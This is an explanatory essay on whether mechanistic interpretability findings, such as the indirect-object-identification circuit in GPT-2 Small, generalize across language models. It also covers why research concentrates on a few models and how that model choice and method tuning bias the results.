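# Choosing Models for Benchmarks of Interpretability Generalization

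## What it means for a finding to hold in another model

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of a neural network produce its outputs and what each part contributes. Its detailed results usually describe one trained network. A much-studied example, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), explains a behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced most of that behaviour to 26 components, which researchers collectively call a circuit.

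Suppose researchers want to test whether a language model released in 2026 also has this circuit. The new model will very probably complete the sentence correctly, but that is only weak evidence of the same circuit, since two networks can compute the same answer in different ways. The researchers also can't look up the 26 components by name in the new model. Before running an experiment, they must define what counts as the same circuit. Any benchmark of whether interpretability findings generalize depends on that definition.

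### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to the vector at each token's position and adds it to that vector, which is therefore a running sum of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

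The task in the example is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to produce whichever of the two names appears only once. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and their connections that performs a given task. The IOI circuit works in three main steps. Duplicate Token Heads, as Wang and colleagues named them, mark the second "John" as a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name into the output. One of the Name Movers is head 9 in layer 9, written 9.9 (both counts start at zero).

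Two kinds of intervention support this account. One is activation patching, which runs the model on one sentence while replacing a chosen component's output with its output on another sentence. If the answer changes, the component carried information the answer depends on. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on sentences in which the two names had swapped roles, the right name's logit went from an average of 3.55 above the wrong name's to 3.16 below it.

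Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which erases the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of its lead for the correct name. But ablating all three Name Movers at once reduced the lead by only 5%, because other heads compensated. An ablation that does no damage is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing, including when the test is repeated in a second model.

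Other findings concern what a model represents. A direction is a vector in a model's activations (the numbers that flow through it) that represents a concept or changes the model's behaviour when added to them. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) isolated a direction for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" cut the probability of "is" as the next word from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

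A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as grammatical number, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts on which it is active.

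### Why head 9.9 stays where it is

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, starting weights and training data. Changing any one of these produces a different instance, so by this definition GPT-2 Small retrained from different random starting weights is already another model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) frames its research question in the same terms, as whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads.

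In one sense, heads that do the same job in different models cannot be expected to have the same number. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If someone swapped heads 4 and 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, along with their weights, the model would compute exactly what it did before. A head's number within its layer is therefore an arbitrary label, and nothing in training favors head 9 for copying names.

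Trott's essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* makes the point with an imaginary paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", numbers 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. (Pythia is a family of models that the non-profit lab EleutherAI trained for research.) If the model were retrained from another random start, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do that job. Pythia-14M has six layers of four heads, so the claim about head 9.9 could not be stated for it. A layer's number is more meaningful than a head's, because layers run in a fixed order and an early layer cannot use what a later one computes.

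SAE features raise the same difficulty. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models that process computer code, points out that each SAE defines its features for one model only, with no given correspondence between the features of two models. Anyone who wants to compare the features has to match them first, and the result will depend partly on how good the match is.

### Findings, methods and new inputs

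"Does it generalize?" can mean several things, and for the IOI task the answers can differ. A finding transfers if a claim about one model's internals is also true of another, for example, if the 2026 model also marks the repeated name and suppresses it. A method transfers if a technique developed on one model works on another. Activation patching could therefore transfer to the 2026 model even if it revealed an entirely different algorithm there.

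Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used a single technique to trace IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B. Although the technique could be used in all three models, a finding from GPT-2 Small did not hold in Pythia-160M. The circuit depended heavily on the order of the two names in GPT-2 Small, but on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. How well the technique transferred also varied by model. It identifies signals that pass between components, and Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether the description fitted the texts that activate the signal better than it fitted random ones. The share of signals that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

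A finding may also fail to hold on new inputs to the same model. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the other name as well ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-Inhibition Heads behaved in a way that their published account of the circuit does not cover.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the matter systematically. They wrote variants of four tasks, for instance IOI with three people instead of two, or in the passive voice, and searched for a circuit on each variant separately. Then they measured how well the circuit from one variant explained the same model's behaviour on another, using a score called faithfulness:

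faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one, G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's lead, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. Across GPT-2 Small, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, each circuit explained the other's variant in 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, both did in 3 of 21 pairs.

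All nine pairs for the simplest task, completing a repeated sequence, transferred both ways, so these figures do not show that every change of wording makes a model use a different mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise reports that, in Pythia models, the heads central to copying are largely the same across inputs grouped by frequency. But when a comparison between models also changes the prompts, we cannot tell which change made a finding fail. In a footnote, Trott allows that prompts could count as part of what a claim is about, along with architecture, weights and data.

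### Five ways to share a mechanism

If component labels carry no meaning across models, researchers need another way to match components. Trott borrows one from neuroscience, where no two brains match cell for cell but researchers still identify cell types by function, connections, position or timing. Trott proposes five such axes of correspondence for language models. The sample claims below apply these axes to the IOI circuit to illustrate the form such claims take. They are not results.

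- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they sit. "Every model tested contains heads that copy the unrepeated name into the output."
- Developmental: the components form at a similar point in training. "Name-copying heads appear after about two billion tokens of training in every model."
- Positional: they occupy similar places, either in absolute terms (layer 9) or relative to the model's depth. "Name-copying heads lie in the last third of the layers."
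- Relational: they stand in similar relations to other components. "Name-copying heads take their cue from heads that suppress the repeated name."
- Configurational: they correspond to similar geometric structures. "The weights of name-copying heads fall in the same region of weight-space in every model."

Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum requirement. Two circuits must do the same job to count as the same circuit, however similar their positions, but they may differ on every other axis. The other four axes add information and can give conflicting results. For example, in Trott's experiment on small Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token were far more consistent in when they formed than in where they formed.

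The functional axis leaves open how finely to describe the function. "The model identifies the name that occurs only once" is true of any model that solves the task, so it gives no information about the model's internals. "Heads of three kinds detect, suppress and copy" is more informative, but it can be false, and it doesn't apply to architectures without attention heads, such as Mamba. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a Mamba model with 370 million parameters solves IOI by shifting the names one position forward and doing the key operations in a hidden state of its 39th layer.

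Two recent comparisons of transformers on IOI show how much the similarity between models depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two models as sharing an interpretation if anything that implements one model's interpretation also implements the other's. In practice, they create many variants of each model with the same mechanism by altering parts that do not matter for the task, then check whether the two models' variants can be told apart by their activations. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. Schiffman ignores individual heads and looks for small subspaces of the activations that are necessary and sufficient for the task. At that level, GPT-2, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 all solve IOI through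 linked subspaces at the same two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence.

The two results do not contradict each other, since Schiffman tested no Pythia model and measured something else. They do mean that "yes, it transfers" is hard to interpret without knowing the level at which the models were compared. Neither result settles the question about the 2026 model, because the newest of these models date from 2024.

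### Universality and the alternative

Much of the field's hope of learning general lessons from single models rests on a hypothesis that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called universality in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They made the claim deliberately speculative and described their evidence as anecdotal. It came from image-recognition networks, several of which had developed similar curve detectors. If the strongest form of the hypothesis held, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for each one in every new model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of models especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over and others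 have to be relearned for each model.

Later work split the hypothesis into two versions. In the strong version, specific features and circuits recur across models. In the weak version, only the underlying principles recur, and the details can change with factors such as architecture, random starting weights and training settings (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found evidence for the weak version and against the strong one in small networks trained on problems from group theory. The networks all used the same general algorithm but implemented it with different representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still includes the hypothesis among the field's core hypotheses, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) observed that researchers who study attention heads often assume some form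 of it without saying so.

The alternative, explaining every model separately, is more practical than it was in 2020 because software can now do part of the search for circuits. If a circuit in a new model is easy to find, there may be little reason to rely on one found in an older model. Trott replies that even with a separate explanation for each model, researchers would still need a vocabulary for saying which models resemble each other and in what respect. That seems right, but if automation were reliable and needed little compute, the transfer of methods would matter more in practice than the transfer of findings.

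### What a benchmark would have to measure

For each finding, a benchmark of generalization needs a claim precise enough to be false in the next model and a stated axis on which the models are supposed to agree. It also has to check that the next model shows the behaviour. Rai and colleagues tested each model only on tasks that it performed with reasonable accuracy. A model that cannot do IOI has no IOI mechanism to compare, so recording it as a failed transfer would confuse a missing ability with a different mechanism. The prompts have to be the same for every model or vary in the same way in each.

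The score should be a matter of degree, with a reference point at each end. Schiffman's study offers a usable pattern. In each model, Schiffman fitted a linear map that predicts the activity at the end of the sentence from the activity at the repeated name, then swapped the activity at the name to see what changed. A model's own map accounted for 77% of the resulting change on average. A map carried over from another model accounted for 60%, and a map carried over with the correspondence between the models scrambled accounted for 0%. Readers need the 77% and 0% figures to judge whether 60% is good or bad.

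Methods need a separate score for how often they produce the right explanation of each model, whether or not the explanations agree across models. This score is harder to obtain because, for most models, nobody knows the right explanation. Testing a finding or method on one more model supports a conclusion about that model only. A conclusion about a model family, or about transformers in general, requires testing several models that differ in architecture, starting weights or training data, and recording which of these differed each time a result failed to carry over.

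## Which models interpretability research studies, and why

Most published interpretability results come from a set of models much too narrow to support general claims about transformers. How narrow depends on what one counts, and the available counts cover either one topic within interpretability or a much wider literature. None gives the share of mechanistic papers that study each model.

### Counting the models

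The most detailed count of which models are studied comes from *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026). It reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of transformer language models, and recorded the model behind each of 3,074 results. BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together accounted for 58%. The four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT) accounted for 62%. BERT is a bidirectional model, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and most current language models are causal, which means they predict the next word from the words before it. Of the studies reviewed, 59% covered only bidirectional models, 28% covered only causal models, and 13% compared the two.

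Graichen and colleagues counted results rather than articles, so an article that reports forty tests of BERT weighs more than one that reports a single test of GPT-2. Only 140 of the articles examined internal mechanisms; the others tested behaviour or trained probes. Graichen and colleagues also excluded recurrent networks and encoder-decoder models, so their figures don't measure how often researchers study those. The count includes work from the years of "BERTology", as Barez and colleagues call the wave of research into BERT's internals. Studies of syntax peaked in 2022, and causal models have dominated since. BERT's 30% share covers all those years, so it is probably well above BERT's share of new work in 2026.

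*What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) is an older count that covers natural language processing (NLP) as a whole, using 7,650 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2023. Zhu and Rzeszotarski used a language model to extract model names from titles and abstracts, then checked the names by hand, which gave them 103 models under 155 spellings. They counted every use of these names in the body of each paper, excluding references, and grouped each model with its descendants, so that GPT-3.5 counted together with GPT-3. In about 80% of the papers, one group accounted for more than half of the paper's model mentions. That proportion of papers was lowest at the last conference in the sample, at 70.2%.

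Mentions are a loose measure of use. One model can get most of the mentions in a paper that experiments on three but describes that one at length, and BERT can get most of the mentions in a paper that never runs it. Grouping models also raises the figure, since a paper comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 counts as a paper about one group.

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* by counting only models that a paper ran. They used Google's Gemma 4 to extract the models from 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP publications, dated from 2018 to June 2026. In a hand check of 425 extracted models, 94.6% were correct. Of the papers, 22,883 used at least one open-weight large language model, whose weights anyone can download. Meta's models, mostly Llama, appeared in 15,126 of these (66%), Alibaba's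 Qwen in 8,788 (38%), Mistral's in 5,359 (23%), Google's in 4,372 (19%) and DeepSeek's in 3,815 (17%). The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, was not among the top five. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions where the model's size was known.

The median paper in this group used three open-weight models, but this count treats two sizes of Llama as two models and includes models used for any purpose, such as labelling data. The Anthology also excludes the general machine-learning conferences and online essays in which much mechanistic work appears.

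*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, used a language model to extract 1,026 findings from papers accepted at one of those conferences, ICLR, in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 papers, most findings rested on a single model, though a few covered as many as 19. Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most common language models. Because "GPT" includes OpenAI's closed models, its rank is weak evidence of how common GPT-2 is. The catalogue excludes claims about networks that researchers trained themselves, which leaves out most work on toy models. It also selected papers with a keyword score that counted both interpretability terms and the names of known models, which may have inflated the lead of familiar models.

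Sharkey, Batson and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the vast majority of work in the field had focused on three families of models: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. This is an expert judgement, given without numbers, and the families are far broader than one developer's product line. The paper's examples of GPT-based work include both the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and a tiny transformer trained to do modular addition, so Llama, Gemma and Qwen could all count as GPT-based too. The judgement is good evidence that the field has neglected other architectures, but it does not show whether researchers now spread their work evenly among recent transformers.

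Three papers from 2026 give some idea of the range. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studied GPT-2 Small on the IOI task, seven years after the model's release. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, used twelve models, but these were only six pretrained models from three families (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3) and an instruction-tuned version of each. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compared 23 models from six families. A proper count would record the models in every mechanistic paper by year. This is feasible, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tagged over 200 interpretability papers by method for *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026).

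### How attention to a model feeds itself

Popularity in NLP only partly explains which models interpretability researchers study. GPT-2 Small has little practical use in 2026, yet researchers still analyze it, partly because each study of a model makes later studies of it easier.

Which models researchers study depends first on access. Activation patching and ablation require a model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems. *Modelpedia* contains almost no findings based on internal interventions for closed models. Among open models, those released early had an advantage. Graichen and colleagues suggest that BERT owes its lead to its early release, its strong performance at the time and its suitability for many research questions. Small models are also easier to study. GPT-2 Small runs on an ordinary processor, and a student can repeat an experiment many times in an afternoon.

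Software also affects which models researchers study. Developers arrange and name the parts of their models differently, so someone has to write code that gives access to internals such as the output of a single attention head. TransformerLens, a library first released in 2022, does this for the models it supports. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used it for all twelve of its models. A researcher who wants to study an unsupported model has to write this code first. Even having to master specialised libraries is an obstacle to using interpretability methods, according to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026).

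Ready-made SAEs add to the advantage. To study a whole model with SAEs, a team normally needs one for each layer, and training them takes computing power and skill. If another group has published a set, the team can download it instead. *Pando* (2026), a test of interpretability methods, is unusually explicit about this effect. It used Gemma-2-2B because the model allowed fast iteration and worked with existing tools, namely Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and a circuit-tracing program. The study then fine-tuned 720 versions of that one model.

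Many recent studies use transcoders, a relative of the SAE. Like an SAE, a transcoder works through a few active features, but it predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input rather than reconstructing the input. Researchers can therefore use it to trace a computation. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used published transcoders for the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the Qwen 3 set, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) loaded SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by name from the SAELens library.

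| Model | Published SAEs or transcoders | Used or cited in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | SAEs for the residual stream at every layer | *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAEs; cross-layer transcoders | *Pando*; *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAEs | *Transformer Key-Value Memories* |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Transcoders (Gemma Scope 2) | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
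| Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs; transcoders | *Transformer Key-Value Memories*; *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Cross-layer transcoders | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Transcoders | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*; *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* |

These studies did not need to list every suite, so others may exist. Still, the table includes neither Mistral, whose models rank third in the count by Dong and colleagues, nor OLMo. Wide use in NLP evidently does not guarantee that a model has the tools interpretability researchers look for.

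Researchers also choose models in which circuits have already been found, because they need known answers to test new circuit-finding methods. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small is the obvious choice. Replications similarly reuse models from earlier work. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how models handle conflicts between facts and false statements, so it had to begin with that study's models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B.

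Reviewers may reinforce the pattern by expecting results on the usual models, but there is less evidence for this. Orgad and colleagues argue that papers can be accepted for the novelty of their method alone, and that many do not test whether their results are robust across architectures. Under such standards, using one familiar model is the easiest way to publish. Dong and colleagues worry instead about NLP reviewers who expect the newest models. That pressure would discourage the use of GPT-2, though it might only replace one standard model with another.

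A model's popularity eventually becomes a reason to choose it. The *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide for newcomers to the field, recommends GPT-2 Small to beginners as "Well-studied, fast, many tutorials" and for SAE research because pre-trained SAEs are available.

Most of the evidence for this account comes from researchers explaining their own choices or guessing at the reasons for others', so it does not show how much each cause contributes. A model's lead can also fade. In the counts by Zhu and Rzeszotarski, BERT and its descendants fell from 55% of model mentions at one conference in 2020 to 25% in 2023. But in the quarter of papers least concerned with language models themselves, their share stayed above 40%. Old models seem to stay in use longest in papers where the choice of model is not the focus. If ready-made tools influence choices as strongly as *Pando* suggests, publishing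 SAEs for a neglected model family would probably increase variety more than asking researchers to diversify.

### The case for studying a few models deeply

There are good reasons for the concentration besides convenience. The first is that knowledge about a single model accumulates. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* looked for features associated with failure on the IOI task, and it could draw on a circuit and SAEs already published for the same model. The same study on a new model would have had to produce both or do without them.

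Results are hard to combine when studies have too little in common. In their syntax review, Graichen and colleagues tried to combine the results of 140 mechanistic articles that used more than 80 specific methods. When they sorted the articles by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too mixed for a straightforward synthesis, so they relied instead on how strong each article's authors considered their own evidence. Spreading the same articles over many more models would have made the groups even smaller.

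Shared models also make methods comparable. If one team tests its method on Gemma and another tests a rival method on Qwen, a difference in scores could come from the methods or the models. Testing both methods on the same model rules out a difference between models as the cause.

Small models also cost less, which leaves money for controls that would be too expensive with a large one. *Pando* used 720 fine-tuned models, 20 for each combination of scenario, explanation type and complexity of the rule the model had to learn. Few academic groups could afford this design with a model a hundred times larger.

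Some research questions leave few models to choose from. Most developers of open-weight models release the finished weights but, as Dong and colleagues point out, not the training data and code. Researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to study when a mechanism forms, and several training runs from different random starts to study how much depends on chance. Pythia offers both for its smaller models, which let Trott compare when and where attention heads form. Pythia models of different sizes also share one design, and *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* argues that this allows researchers to study the effect of size in isolation.

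Another advantage of downloaded weights is that nobody can withdraw them. Of the NLP papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34% used at least one that the provider had shut down by June 2026. Researchers can still repeat an experiment on GPT-2 Small with exactly the same network.

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) defends the choice of GPT-2 Small by comparing it to the laboratory mouse. The study examined how models learn "impossible" languages, artificial ones whose rules no human language follows. A much stronger model might learn these by memorization alone, which would hide any preference for natural languages. A weak model is therefore better suited to this study, as well as cheaper.

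All of this supports studying a few models closely, but it doesn't support the same paper's claim that experiments well tested on GPT-2 Small transfer easily to most language models because those models share its basic architecture. Models with the same architecture can still differ in starting weights and training data, and Franco and colleagues have already found a counterexample in the contrast between the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia-160M.

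More work on one model cannot close this gap. If a researcher measures the effect of ablating a head in GPT-2 Small on 100,000 sentences instead of 100, the estimate for that model becomes far more precise, but the researcher learns nothing more about how the effect varies across models. The effect in GPT-2 Small may be typical or highly unusual. Pythia's controlled design has a similar limitation. Because its models share an architecture and training data, researchers can use them to study what changes with size, but not to determine which findings depend on that architecture or data.

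However, studying one model in depth need not take effort away from studying many. A deep study of one model can produce a specific prediction, and testing that prediction on another model usually takes less work than explaining that model from scratch. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* roughly followed this plan. It repeated the original experiments on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B, then ran them on Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating them on the familiar models helped check the procedure. If a result reappears in those models but not in the new one, the cause is less likely to be a faulty replication and more likely to be a real difference between the models.

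## How choosing and reusing the same models biases findings

Researchers picked GPT-2 Small for convenience and kept using it partly because earlier work on it had succeeded. Choosing models this way can make findings look more general than they are. Researchers may keep the models that are easiest to explain, adjust their methods to those models, or run so many tests on them that some succeed by chance. If they had picked GPT-2 Small at random from all transformers, results from it would be an imprecise guide to other models, but not a biased one.

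### Keeping the models that are easy to explain

We call a model legible if existing interpretability methods give clear results on it. A researcher who tries a method on several models will usually continue with the one on which it worked best. If others adopt the same model, the field ends up with one that is probably more legible than average, even if nobody intends it.

An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Ten models differ in true legibility, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Researchers see only a score, which is true legibility plus measurement noise from sources such as the choice of prompts. The noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The field adopts the model with the highest score.

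If both quantities follow a normal distribution and are independent, their variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The adopted model's expected score is therefore 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. Half of the variance in the scores is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead is luck, and a team that measures the same model again should expect about 1.1. For a new model drawn at random, the expected score is 0. The balance between luck and real legibility depends on the noise:

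| Standard deviation of the noise | Expected score when adopted | Expected score on a retest | Expected score of a random new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

Retesting on the same model corrects only for luck. The rest of the lead is real but specific to the adopted model. In the first row, where there is no noise, every replication on the adopted model succeeds, yet the result still overestimates what other models would show by 1.5 standard deviations.

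The example is exaggerated in one respect, because researchers also choose models for their size, release date and available software, which may have little to do with legibility. The bias is smaller when the choice of model is less closely linked to legibility.

### Is GoogLeNet unusually easy to interpret?

Evidence on this point comes from image recognition, where researchers have compared how easy many models are to interpret. Much of the early work there focused on GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared GoogLeNet with eight other models, all larger and most newer.

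The study tested how well people could predict what activates a single unit of a network, such as one channel in a layer. Participants saw example images that activated the unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine models. None of the other eight models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although most differences were not statistically significant.

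A follow-up study, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two images look. This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The program's scores closely matched the human results for the original nine models (a correlation of 0.98). The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest.

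We would expect this result if researchers had settled on GoogLeNet because it was legible, but it doesn't prove that they did. Selection from a few candidates wouldn't normally produce such an extreme result. In the example with ten models, the adopted model would be more legible than a random new one about 80% of the time, which is far from first place among 835. The follow-up also found that legibility tends to fall as classification accuracy rises, both across models and during the training of a single model. GoogLeNet is an old and comparatively inaccurate classifier, so it might have ranked high even if nobody had studied it. Separating these explanations would require knowing which models researchers tried and dropped before GoogLeNet became popular.

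Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also found a flaw in the test itself, using a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. For two of the nine models, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating examples let them rule out the wrong answer. ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the 2023 results, 83% to 80%, but using the control scores as baselines reverses the order, with ViT-B/32 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. Nobody has measured this baseline for GoogLeNet, and because the automated score relies on the same choice between two images, the flaw may affect that ranking too.

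Colin and colleagues then ran a different test on six vision transformers. Two were older supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images for use in many tasks. The researchers used SAEs to extract features from each model's final representation, showed participants what activated a feature, and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, the supervised ViT-B scored 86 and the four foundation models, all about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. Written descriptions of the features gave a similar ranking.

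The results are mixed as evidence for selection. As with GoogLeNet, older models came out as more legible than newer ones. But DINOv2, which Colin and colleagues say researchers have often treated as a reference for interpretable representations, had the lowest score on the clicking test. Participants were also most confident in their descriptions of its features, although those descriptions agreed with each other less than the descriptions for any other model. So a model can become a favourite because it seems legible, even if it isn't. In the example, the noise would then include a consistent error in researchers' impressions, which further informal testing would not remove.

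The study covered only six models, too few to establish a general trend. It found no significant correlation between legibility and performance on any of three vision tasks, whereas the 835-model study did find one between legibility and classification accuracy. The two studies used different models, units and tests, so either result could depend on how legibility was defined. Neither study measured language models, and the case that selection biases findings about them rests mainly on the mechanism and on researchers' reports of their own choices.

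### Searching under the streetlight

Critics of interpretability research say that researchers study models and tasks their methods can already explain, then present the results as progress on explaining AI systems in general. They compare this to an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere.

The choice of tasks is easier to document. Many methods for finding circuits need pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as which name appears twice. These pairs are readily available for IOI, but someone has to construct them for an ordinary set of questions and answers. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) identify the need to construct pairs as the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit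 discovery to a standard set of tasks. Studying how a model comes to refuse a harmful request is harder than studying IOI, though the answer probably matters more.

The vision results lend some support to the criticism as it applies to models. The four foundation models that Colin and colleagues tested were less legible than the older model of the same size. Developers increasingly use foundation models in medical decision support and autonomous driving, where people have good reason to want explanations.

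Easy cases are a sensible place to start testing a new method, and they can teach lessons that apply to hard ones. For example, Wang and colleagues discovered in GPT-2 Small that other heads compensate for ablated Name Movers, which is a reason to be careful with ablation in any model. These are good reasons to study easy cases, but they don't justify treating the success rate in those cases as an estimate of the success rate in general. The criticism is most persuasive when a paper does so without comment, and much less persuasive when the paper reports the models and tasks on which its method failed.

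### When a method fits only the model it came from

Even a fair choice of model can lead to bias if researchers then adjust a method until it works on that model. The logit lens is a clear case. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020 to read GPT-2's provisional guesses at the next word. Since the residual stream is a running sum, and the model converts the final sum into token scores, the lens simply applies that conversion early:

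LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] W

Here h is the vector at an intermediate layer, LayerNorm rescales it, and W is the model's own matrix for turning vectors into scores. In effect, the lens sets the contributions of all later layers to zero. This gave sensible results in GPT-2, where the guesses moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the logit lens often failed in other model families. On one text, even a version of the lens adapted to the GPT-Neo family produced no interpretable guess before layer 21 of EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half of the layers was often the word the model had just read.

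Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons. The later layers of a model may add something that is far from zero on average, so that leaving it out distorts the result. The way a model represents information can also drift from layer to layer, while the lens assumes that every layer uses the format of the last one. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

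The matrix A converts the layer's format into the final one, and the vector b represents the average contribution of the later layers. They fit both to make the lens's output match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting lens worked better than the logit lens in every model family they tested, and it found plausible guesses in early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens had found none.

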